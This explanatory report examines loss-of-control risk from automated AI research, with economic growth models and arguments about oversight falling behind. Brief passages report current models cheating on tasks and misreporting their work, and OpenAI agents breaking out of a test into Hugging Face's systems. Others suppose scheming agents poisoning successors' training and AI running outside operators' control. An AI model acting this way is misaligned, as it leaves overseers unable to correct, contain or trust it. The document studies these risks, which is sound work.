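# Loss of control risk from automated AI research and development

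## What the risk is and how it differs from misbehaviour by today's models

AI companies now use their existing AI systems to build new ones, and these systems already write most of the companies' code. In late 2026, much research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, starts with a person who decides what to find out and hands the job to a research agent. A research agent is an AI system that plans, writes and runs code, and carries out experiments over many steps without someone directing each one. It may start other agents to share the work, and the person later judges the results. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report.

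Loss of control means a state in which people can no longer correct, replace or stop an AI system, or limit its effects. Automated AI research could lead to this if large numbers of agents working in parallel made years of progress in months, with so little human involvement that nobody noticed a serious flaw in the resulting systems until it was too late to fix.

### How a model gets built, and which parts agents do

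The systems are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first collect data, chiefly text, and build practice tasks. They then train the model, using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, so that its output improves. The model first learns to predict text. It then attempts tasks, and the training procedure reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high score (reinforcement learning). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the product as "grown more than designed". Developers choose the training procedure, but they cannot tell from their code what the finished system will do in a new situation.

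A large training run can take three months or more, so researchers first test ideas on a small scale and use only the most successful ones in the main run. Most of what people call AI research consists of these experiments. After training, developers evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves, then deploy it. A company often uses a new model internally before releasing it to the public, and one of its first uses may be to help build the next model.

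Agents are strongest in the middle of this process. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, splits the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into those phases, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that writing research and infrastructure code was the largest use in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. That fraction probably understates agents' role in planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that its model Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and falls well short of them at choosing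 which goals to pursue. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### From Good's argument to the companies' plans

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), long before the technology existed. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often drop this condition, which *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) restores.

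Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have since doubted this, as Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A machine that can design a better machine might find each further improvement harder than the last, and the process could stop. Good also had in mind a machine that outdoes people at everything, but a system only needs to be good at AI research to speed it up.

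OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026, it said it had met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system working under human supervision. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the same plan as a set of agents that can independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. A large part of the concern about loss of control is how much supervision such a system would actually get.

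Pachocki gives two main reasons for OpenAI to go ahead with automating its research. OpenAI believes that a developer that does not do so will fall behind. It also wants automated researchers to work on defences against dangerous AI and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor.

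Unlike OpenAI, which has published deadlines, Anthropic has published scenarios. In one, the trend stalls and today's AI abilities spread through the economy. This might happen because more training does not produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely. In another, AI does most of the development work while people keep choosing the directions and judging the results. Anthropic believes this is probably where the world is heading. In the last scenario, AI systems design their own successors. The speed of progress then depends on computing power and on how fast the systems find efficiencies, and people mostly check the output of an AI-run laboratory. Anthropic is least sure what happens to alignment in this scenario.

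### Five claims that make up the risk

A fast, automated laboratory is not yet a loss of control. To get from one to the other takes five claims, and someone can accept some of them while rejecting the rest:

1. AI systems will come to do most or all AI research.
2. This will make AI progress much faster.
3. Human oversight will fall behind.
4. The systems doing the research will be misaligned to some degree, and the misalignment will carry over into their successors.
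5. By the time people understand what has happened, they will be unable to reverse it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking the whole chain seriously. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote it with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios. Because of this overlap, agreement among these documents is not independent confirmation, but the warning is somewhat more credible because people building the technology put their names to it.

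Whether AI will do most of the research depends mainly on whether agents acquire the judgement to choose problems, know which results to trust and tell when an approach won't work. If they never do, they will remain very productive assistants. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances by flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. This is a reasonable argument that AI could do most of the research, but it is much weaker support for the claim that AI could do all of it.

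Automating AI research would not necessarily speed it up. Chan and colleagues list several things that could hold it back even with unlimited researchers: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing hardware and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some training runs take a long time. They describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, but think it allows for a radical acceleration.

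The claim about oversight is less speculative, because some of the strain is already visible. Anthropic's engineers produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues describe a slower effect, in which people who stop doing the research lose both the expertise to spot its flaws and the opportunities to do so. Nobody yet knows how to get AI systems to check other AI systems reliably, which would be the obvious remedy. OpenAI has mainly monitored the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less as models improve.

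Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intend. An agent that covertly pursues its own goals (researchers call this scheming) might pass misalignment to its successor by sabotaging, or "poisoning", the successor's training, as Chan and colleagues describe. Misalignment could also pass between generations without any such intent. Scribner mentions research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. Anthropic worries that the rare faults of present models could compound over generations, becoming more frequent while people understand them less. It also allows that well-aligned models could discover better alignment methods than people have, or be wise enough to stop if they cannot. OpenAI's strategy relies heavily on models discovering such methods, so the automation that creates the risk is also meant to help reduce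 it.

The claim that loss of control would be irreversible is the hardest to test, because a clear demonstration would require the disaster to happen. Chan and colleagues imagine AI systems that keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain and that act against human interests. The most extreme possible outcome they include is human extinction. They also give reasons why things might go better. AI could surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would leave time to respond, and it could also speed up safety research.

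The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its claims. Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. That calculation is a little misleading, though, because each claim can be true to a greater or lesser degree. Oversight could fail at a company where research goes only three times faster, and a badly misaligned system could do lasting damage without a large speed-up. Slower progress makes the later claims less likely but doesn't rule them out.

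### How this differs from misbehaviour by current models

Today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their own work. Developers and outside testers regularly catch this misbehaviour, and although some of it has done real harm, people can still respond. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. Loss of control is a situation in which such responses no longer work.

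The worry about today's models is that they commit particular bad acts, whereas the worry about loss of control is that people could no longer correct such acts. Misbehaviour is already happening. Loss of control through automated research may be only a few years off if OpenAI keeps to its dates, or may never happen if one of the five claims fails. Testers can count how often a model cheats, change the training and count again. They can't test loss of control this way, so the case that it is a risk has to rest on economic models, experiments with artificial set-ups and early signs. This leaves room for critics, such as those Scribner cites, who see the present milestones as progress in automated coding and not as a sign of coming disaster.

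The concerns may still be connected, because the first systems able to automate AI research will be developed from today's. The same companies will train them, probably with similar methods, and today's models will have done part of the work. A habit of cheating that developers fail to remove now could appear in the agent that later designs a training run. Improvements can carry over too. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress on alignment may not keep far enough ahead of progress in general ability. Current misbehaviour is therefore some evidence about the fourth claim and about oversight, but it is little evidence about whether research will accelerate.

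### Partial automation, full automation and an intelligence explosion

Sources often conflate these, and the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) notes that some companies use it for any contribution by AI to improving AI, and others only for a fully autonomous loop. In the loose sense, it isn't new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, observes in the article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, by contrast means the autonomous version when he calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

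Partial automation covers a wide range. Epoch AI grades each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At grade 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At grade 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Anthropic describes its own research in nearly the same words, and by its count Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work, which corresponds to grade 4.

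As long as people remain necessary for some steps, those steps limit the gain. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up cap its overall pace. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, with the steps done in sequence, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Progress may also speed up less than labour does, because labour is only one of the things that research requires. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* makes this point about a company whose staff in effect work five times faster but whose models would not necessarily improve five times faster.

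Full automation removes the human steps and the limit they impose. It does not require AI to do every task that human researchers do now. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems doing research might not need memos summarising key results if they have other ways to communicate.

The term "intelligence explosion" refers to the speed of progress, regardless of who does the work. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They are mainly concerned with a software-driven explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code on roughly the same hardware, because a company can put an improved model back to work almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. Full automation might not produce an explosion if ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. An explosion might also begin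 before full automation, since AI that does most of the work could already speed up research greatly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not accounting for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that waits for full automation before tightening its safeguards could be acting late.

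## Economic models of how fast automated research could go

Economists have adapted models of how new ideas drive economic growth to work out when automating AI research would make it much faster. In these models, progress depends on how many people are looking for ideas and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Automating AI research adds a feedback loop, because better AI can do more of the work of finding ideas that improve AI.

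### How many researchers a company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated research workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number used in one researcher's day of work. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models write in, usually a word or part of one. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. This gives 20 million automated researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading AI companies employ today. The number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

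The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as top researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. If such a system had to write 100 times as much to do a day's work, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000. It also assumes that all the hardware OpenAI uses to run models would go to the automated researchers, leaving none for customers, and it doesn't count the hardware their experiments would need. It is therefore best read as an upper limit on labour under favourable assumptions.

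The workforce would also grow without any new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply it a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But 20 million researchers would get results less than ten thousand times as fast as two thousand would, and the growth model is meant to estimate how much faster.

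### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A stands for the quality of AI software, dA/dt for the speed at which it improves, and E for the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls "stepping on toes" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, each 1% improvement in A takes more labour than the last.

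With human researchers, effective labour E grows only as fast as companies can hire, but with full automation it depends on A. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. If A instead measures how efficiently a company can train models, doubling it gives the company better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that E still rises in proportion to A in this case, but admit that this is questionable.

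Putting E = kA into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. As the software improves, its percentage growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

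Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

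If λ = 0.8 and β = 1 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The same nine doublings then take more than six years, and by the end progress has slowed to less than a third of its starting pace.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
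| Seventh doubling | 0.9 months | 4.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, relative to the start | 11 times | unchanged | 0.29 times |

These examples start from today's pace and leave out any jump in pace when the automated researchers first begin work. Such a jump could be large even if r were below 1, since a company would go from thousands of researchers to millions. The accelerating example also can't continue for long, because if every doubling took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

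The speed depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on r. Halving both leaves r at 1.39 but reduces the difference between them to about 0.2, so a tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17. This matters because the example's λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, and a value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output.

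### How good the estimates of r are

The numbers in the example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared it with estimates of how quickly the field's algorithms had become more efficient. An r of 1 means that efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and an r of 2 means that it quadruples.

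The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields, but the 90% intervals are much less conclusive. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values at which progress would fade quite quickly.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers misses. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of the research budget, these figures imply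 an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. But this method ignores research outside the AI companies, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

Another problem is that computing hardware grew rapidly over the whole period, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough hardware to exploit them. In that case, if hardware stopped growing, AI would stop improving too, however many better algorithms the automated researchers found. An estimate of r made while hardware was growing would not reflect this limit at all.

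The true value of r could also be higher than the estimates. Most estimates consider only the main training run and leave out later training and better tools for the finished model. They also count a smarter researcher as some number of ordinary ones, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may never match one genius. Overall, the evidence makes an r above 1 plausible, but it can't show that r would stay there once hardware stopped growing and AI did the research.

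### Whether experiments would run short of hardware

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a company with 20 million automated researchers would have no more chips for testing than it had before. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how well labour can substitute for hardware. A shortage of chips would slow research only slightly if careful thought can replace many experiments, but if every idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

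Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for an explosion depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, λ greater than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers alone could have produced an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

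The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024, as computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes for each other. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

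Useful experiments may have to grow as AI models do, so in another version of their estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than salaries. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

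The same 27 observations (one for each company in each year) therefore support opposite conclusions. Both results also rely on bold guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They warn that the version with large experiments could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A different constant ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but the gap between these figures shows how little outsiders know about how much computing companies use for research.

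In the middle case, with σ equal to 1, computing constrains research but doesn't set a hard limit. Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two thirds of research inputs and labour at one third. Extra labour then has only a third of its usual effect, so all their estimates of r fall to a third of their previous values, between about 0.3 and 0.6. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling would take 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

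Software improvements might get around the shortage, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for automated researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, because the same improvements also make those models bigger. Getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would help. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. If they could learn everything from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand times as many. But a one-off gain like this would not change the long-run condition for an explosion, because the predictions would have to keep improving to do that.

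Research might also speed up a great deal before hardware limits it. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a common version of the formula in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That rules out endless acceleration, but a year of progress at the normal pace would still take only about 12 days. The limit is very sensitive to σ, though. If labour and computing have equal weight, the maximum speed-up falls to about fourfold when σ is 0.67 and twofold when σ is 0.5.

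This is probably the most important disagreement in the literature, and existing data can't settle it. Ho and Whitfill suggest two tests. The first would give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they invent. The second would measure how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledge that only a company able to afford the largest runs could do the second test properly.

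### Data and tasks that AI cannot do

AI companies have trained their models on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. The usual reply is that models can generate their own practice material for reinforcement learning, at least in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. AI research has many such tasks, since an agent can change training code and measure whether the model improves.

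This reply is more convincing for AI research than for most other work. In biology, for instance, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that are enough to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter for the wider economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, so an AI company's software might improve extremely fast while its products get only a little better at most jobs.

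Research tasks that resist automation could be a bottleneck inside the company too. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that initially use equal amounts of computing. If AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by only about half, and progress then stalls unless AI improves the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If low-level code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no rewrite can more than double its speed.

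They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches something AI cannot yet improve, then slows. At first, a spurt would look much like an explosion.

How long a spurt lasts depends on how fast AI takes over the tasks that still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more tasks. Cheaper AI gets more work done on tasks that AI can already do, but this helps less and less if people still have to do the rest. More capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out hardware for training and experiments, so it isolates the effect of replacing human labour.

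Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't necessarily prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Their model covers several sectors, including hardware, and allows improvements in one sector to help the others and greater economic output to pay for more research. In a simple simulation where all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors are automated, growth becomes infinite within six years, so the model stops being realistic some time before then.

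The result shows that bottlenecks do not necessarily stop research from speeding up, but it depends on an assumption about the pace of automation. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### How long each round takes

Adding researchers doesn't make a three-month training run finish sooner. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A company whose main training runs still took three months could not match that pace by training each new model from scratch, unless each were many times better than the last.

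A company can get around this in two ways. It can keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools, which takes less time than starting again, or it can make training itself more efficient. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for training runs and experiments, and suggest that further improvements could keep shortening both. Chan and colleagues think these approaches could help but do not know by how much.

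Ord shows that the time each round of improvement takes matters even more than the usual equations suggest. Those equations treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, capability stays finite at any given time, even if the gain in each round is enormous.

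He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. But if no doubling can take less than a month, speed eventually doubles every month and never becomes infinite.

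It would still grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust models in which growth reaches infinity in finite time, but it offers little reassurance to people who would have to supervise the process. Growth can be faster than exponential for a long time without reaching infinity in finite time, and Ord considers this the normal case once models account for the time each round takes.

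He thinks a plausible explosion would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over and each round gets shorter, and settle at a much faster constant rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Progress would then level off as the systems approach a limit. That limit could come from the chips, the training data or the type of algorithm, and might lie far below any theoretical maximum of intelligence.

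How short a round of improvement can be depends on what AI is improving. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, a new main training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of useful changes quickly. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times (how long each round takes).

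### Limits to working in parallel

A company can't double its research progress by having a second team make the same discoveries as the first. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that growth models ignore this problem when the number of researchers becomes very large. The models allow for some duplication, since λ can be below 1, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. His counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

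AI research is also hard to speed up by doing more work in parallel. Many calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make a single run finish sooner. A million automated researchers would also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid testing the same idea. They could not try everything at once, because a very large model has more possible settings than any conceivable computer could store.

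Trammell extends the usual model by including the ability to coordinate research, which he treats as a technology that can improve. If this ability grows at least as fast as the automated workforce, his model gives the same result as the usual one. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI software in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress once without causing continuous acceleration.

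New copies of an AI system start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experimental records without the years of training people need. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

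Nobody has measured how quickly coordination would have to improve. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to see at what size adding agents stops helping. Unlike many tests of hardware limits, this would not require one of the world's largest training runs.

### How close AI is to speeding itself up

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, offers a much simpler model, in which research ability improves at a rate proportional to its current level. This gives exponential growth, but it assumes that AI overcomes all bottlenecks. Lermen cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that bottlenecks such as diminishing returns, finite data and hardware supply could prevent explosive growth.

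Sceptics have an advantage because a single severe bottleneck is enough to stop the acceleration, whereas an explosion requires AI to get past every bottleneck. But they would also have to show that the bottleneck takes effect early. If progress stopped only after a thirtyfold speed-up, Thorstad would be right to doubt endless growth, but there would still be a very dangerous year or two.

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid arguing about each bottleneck separately by estimating the strength of the whole loop. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company had a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of hardware. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Three numbers determine the answer:

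- the return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
- how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient;
- how much research effort rises when capability does.

An acceleration sustains itself if the product of these numbers is more than 1. Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score, so each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this standard.

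Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that AI progress had not reached self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

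The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work. Even a correct figure would overstate the gain in research as a whole, which also needs hardware. Both errors inflate the 9% estimate. But 9% is an average, and recent improvements have probably been worth more than early ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research computing had risen a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues infer that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

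The calculation is rough, but companies could improve it by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the cost of running AI for research. Without such data, outsiders might not learn that the loop had become self-sustaining until progress had visibly sped up. METR's measurements of AI progress would be among the first places to look for that speedup.

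### What the models cannot show

All of these models need a single number for the quality of AI, and nobody knows what it should be. Most use efficiency because it is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord points out that they therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which is not quite what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by arguing that unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would have had little effect on the world. Ord thinks efficiency may still give a lower bound, since AI could also use its labour to become smarter.

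The same progress can also look different on different scales. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a steady rate, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their improvement is exponential on the underlying scale. METR's time horizon has a related problem. It measures the length of tasks that a system completes half the time, and it could in principle become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on that type of task. Ord notes that such a system could still be uncreative or slow to learn.

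Another weakness is that economists have tested these equations mainly on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in a year. Trammell's work suggests one way the equations could fail at such speeds, and there may be others that nobody has noticed because no field of research has ever grown this fast.

Even good data from the early stages would not show how growth would continue. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual equation would suggest growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that the same figures fit a curve that accelerates forever but never reaches infinity. They would also fit a growth spurt that ended the following month.

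The agreement between the studies is weaker than it looks because they are not all independent tests. A small group of people wrote most of them, and several use the same equation and much of the same data. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the study of hardware limits and the calculation of the 15% threshold. Davidson co-wrote the model with several sectors, the Forethought report and the article by Chan and colleagues. They have been open about the weaknesses of their work, and Whitfill's own studies include some of the strongest evidence against an explosion.

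None of the equations includes human oversight or the AI systems' goals. The models could imply that a company might have five weeks to check what would now be a year's worth of changes. Whether people could do that, and what would happen if they missed something, depends on how oversight works and how it fails.

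## Arguments about how control could be lost

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and being able to use that understanding to correct it. The paper calls the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could widen this gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people able to check it. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave much fuller records than human researchers do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Most arguments that control could be lost give reasons to expect the gap to widen.

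### More output than people can read

Lermen imagines a company running 10,000 research agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, for a total of about a trillion tokens a day. The company also has 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they read an average of roughly 100 million words a day. If one token counts as one word, that is about a ten-thousandth of the output. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents grew at the same rate, the share people read would fall to about a millionth within four years. Lermen concludes that people could oversee such a company only through summaries written by AI.

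The number of agents in this calculation is realistic, since Anthropic already had about three times as many in August. The speed is more doubtful, because it comes from a report of what Nvidia's Blackwell chips achieved with one model, and because agents spend time waiting for experiments to finish (though Lermen expects companies to give the idle hardware to other agents). But even if the agents wrote at a hundredth of that speed, the readers would see only 1% of the output.

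Chan and colleagues estimate that one researcher's day of work equals 500,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens is about 2 million researcher-days. Each agent would do the work of nearly 200 researchers, because it would produce a day's worth of tokens in about eight minutes and run around the clock. The 2 million figure is consistent with the estimate of 20 million automated researchers on OpenAI's hardware, which was based on ten times as many tokens a day.

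The conversion also shows a weakness in Lermen's comparison. Reading 500,000 words at 250 a minute takes 33 hours, so reading every token from one researcher's day would take more than four working days. But nobody supervises human researchers this way. Most of the tokens are drafts, dead ends and routine code, while a supervisor mainly needs to see the conclusions, the evidence for them and any decision that would be hard to undo. The heads of governments and large companies already rely on summaries of work they could never read in full.

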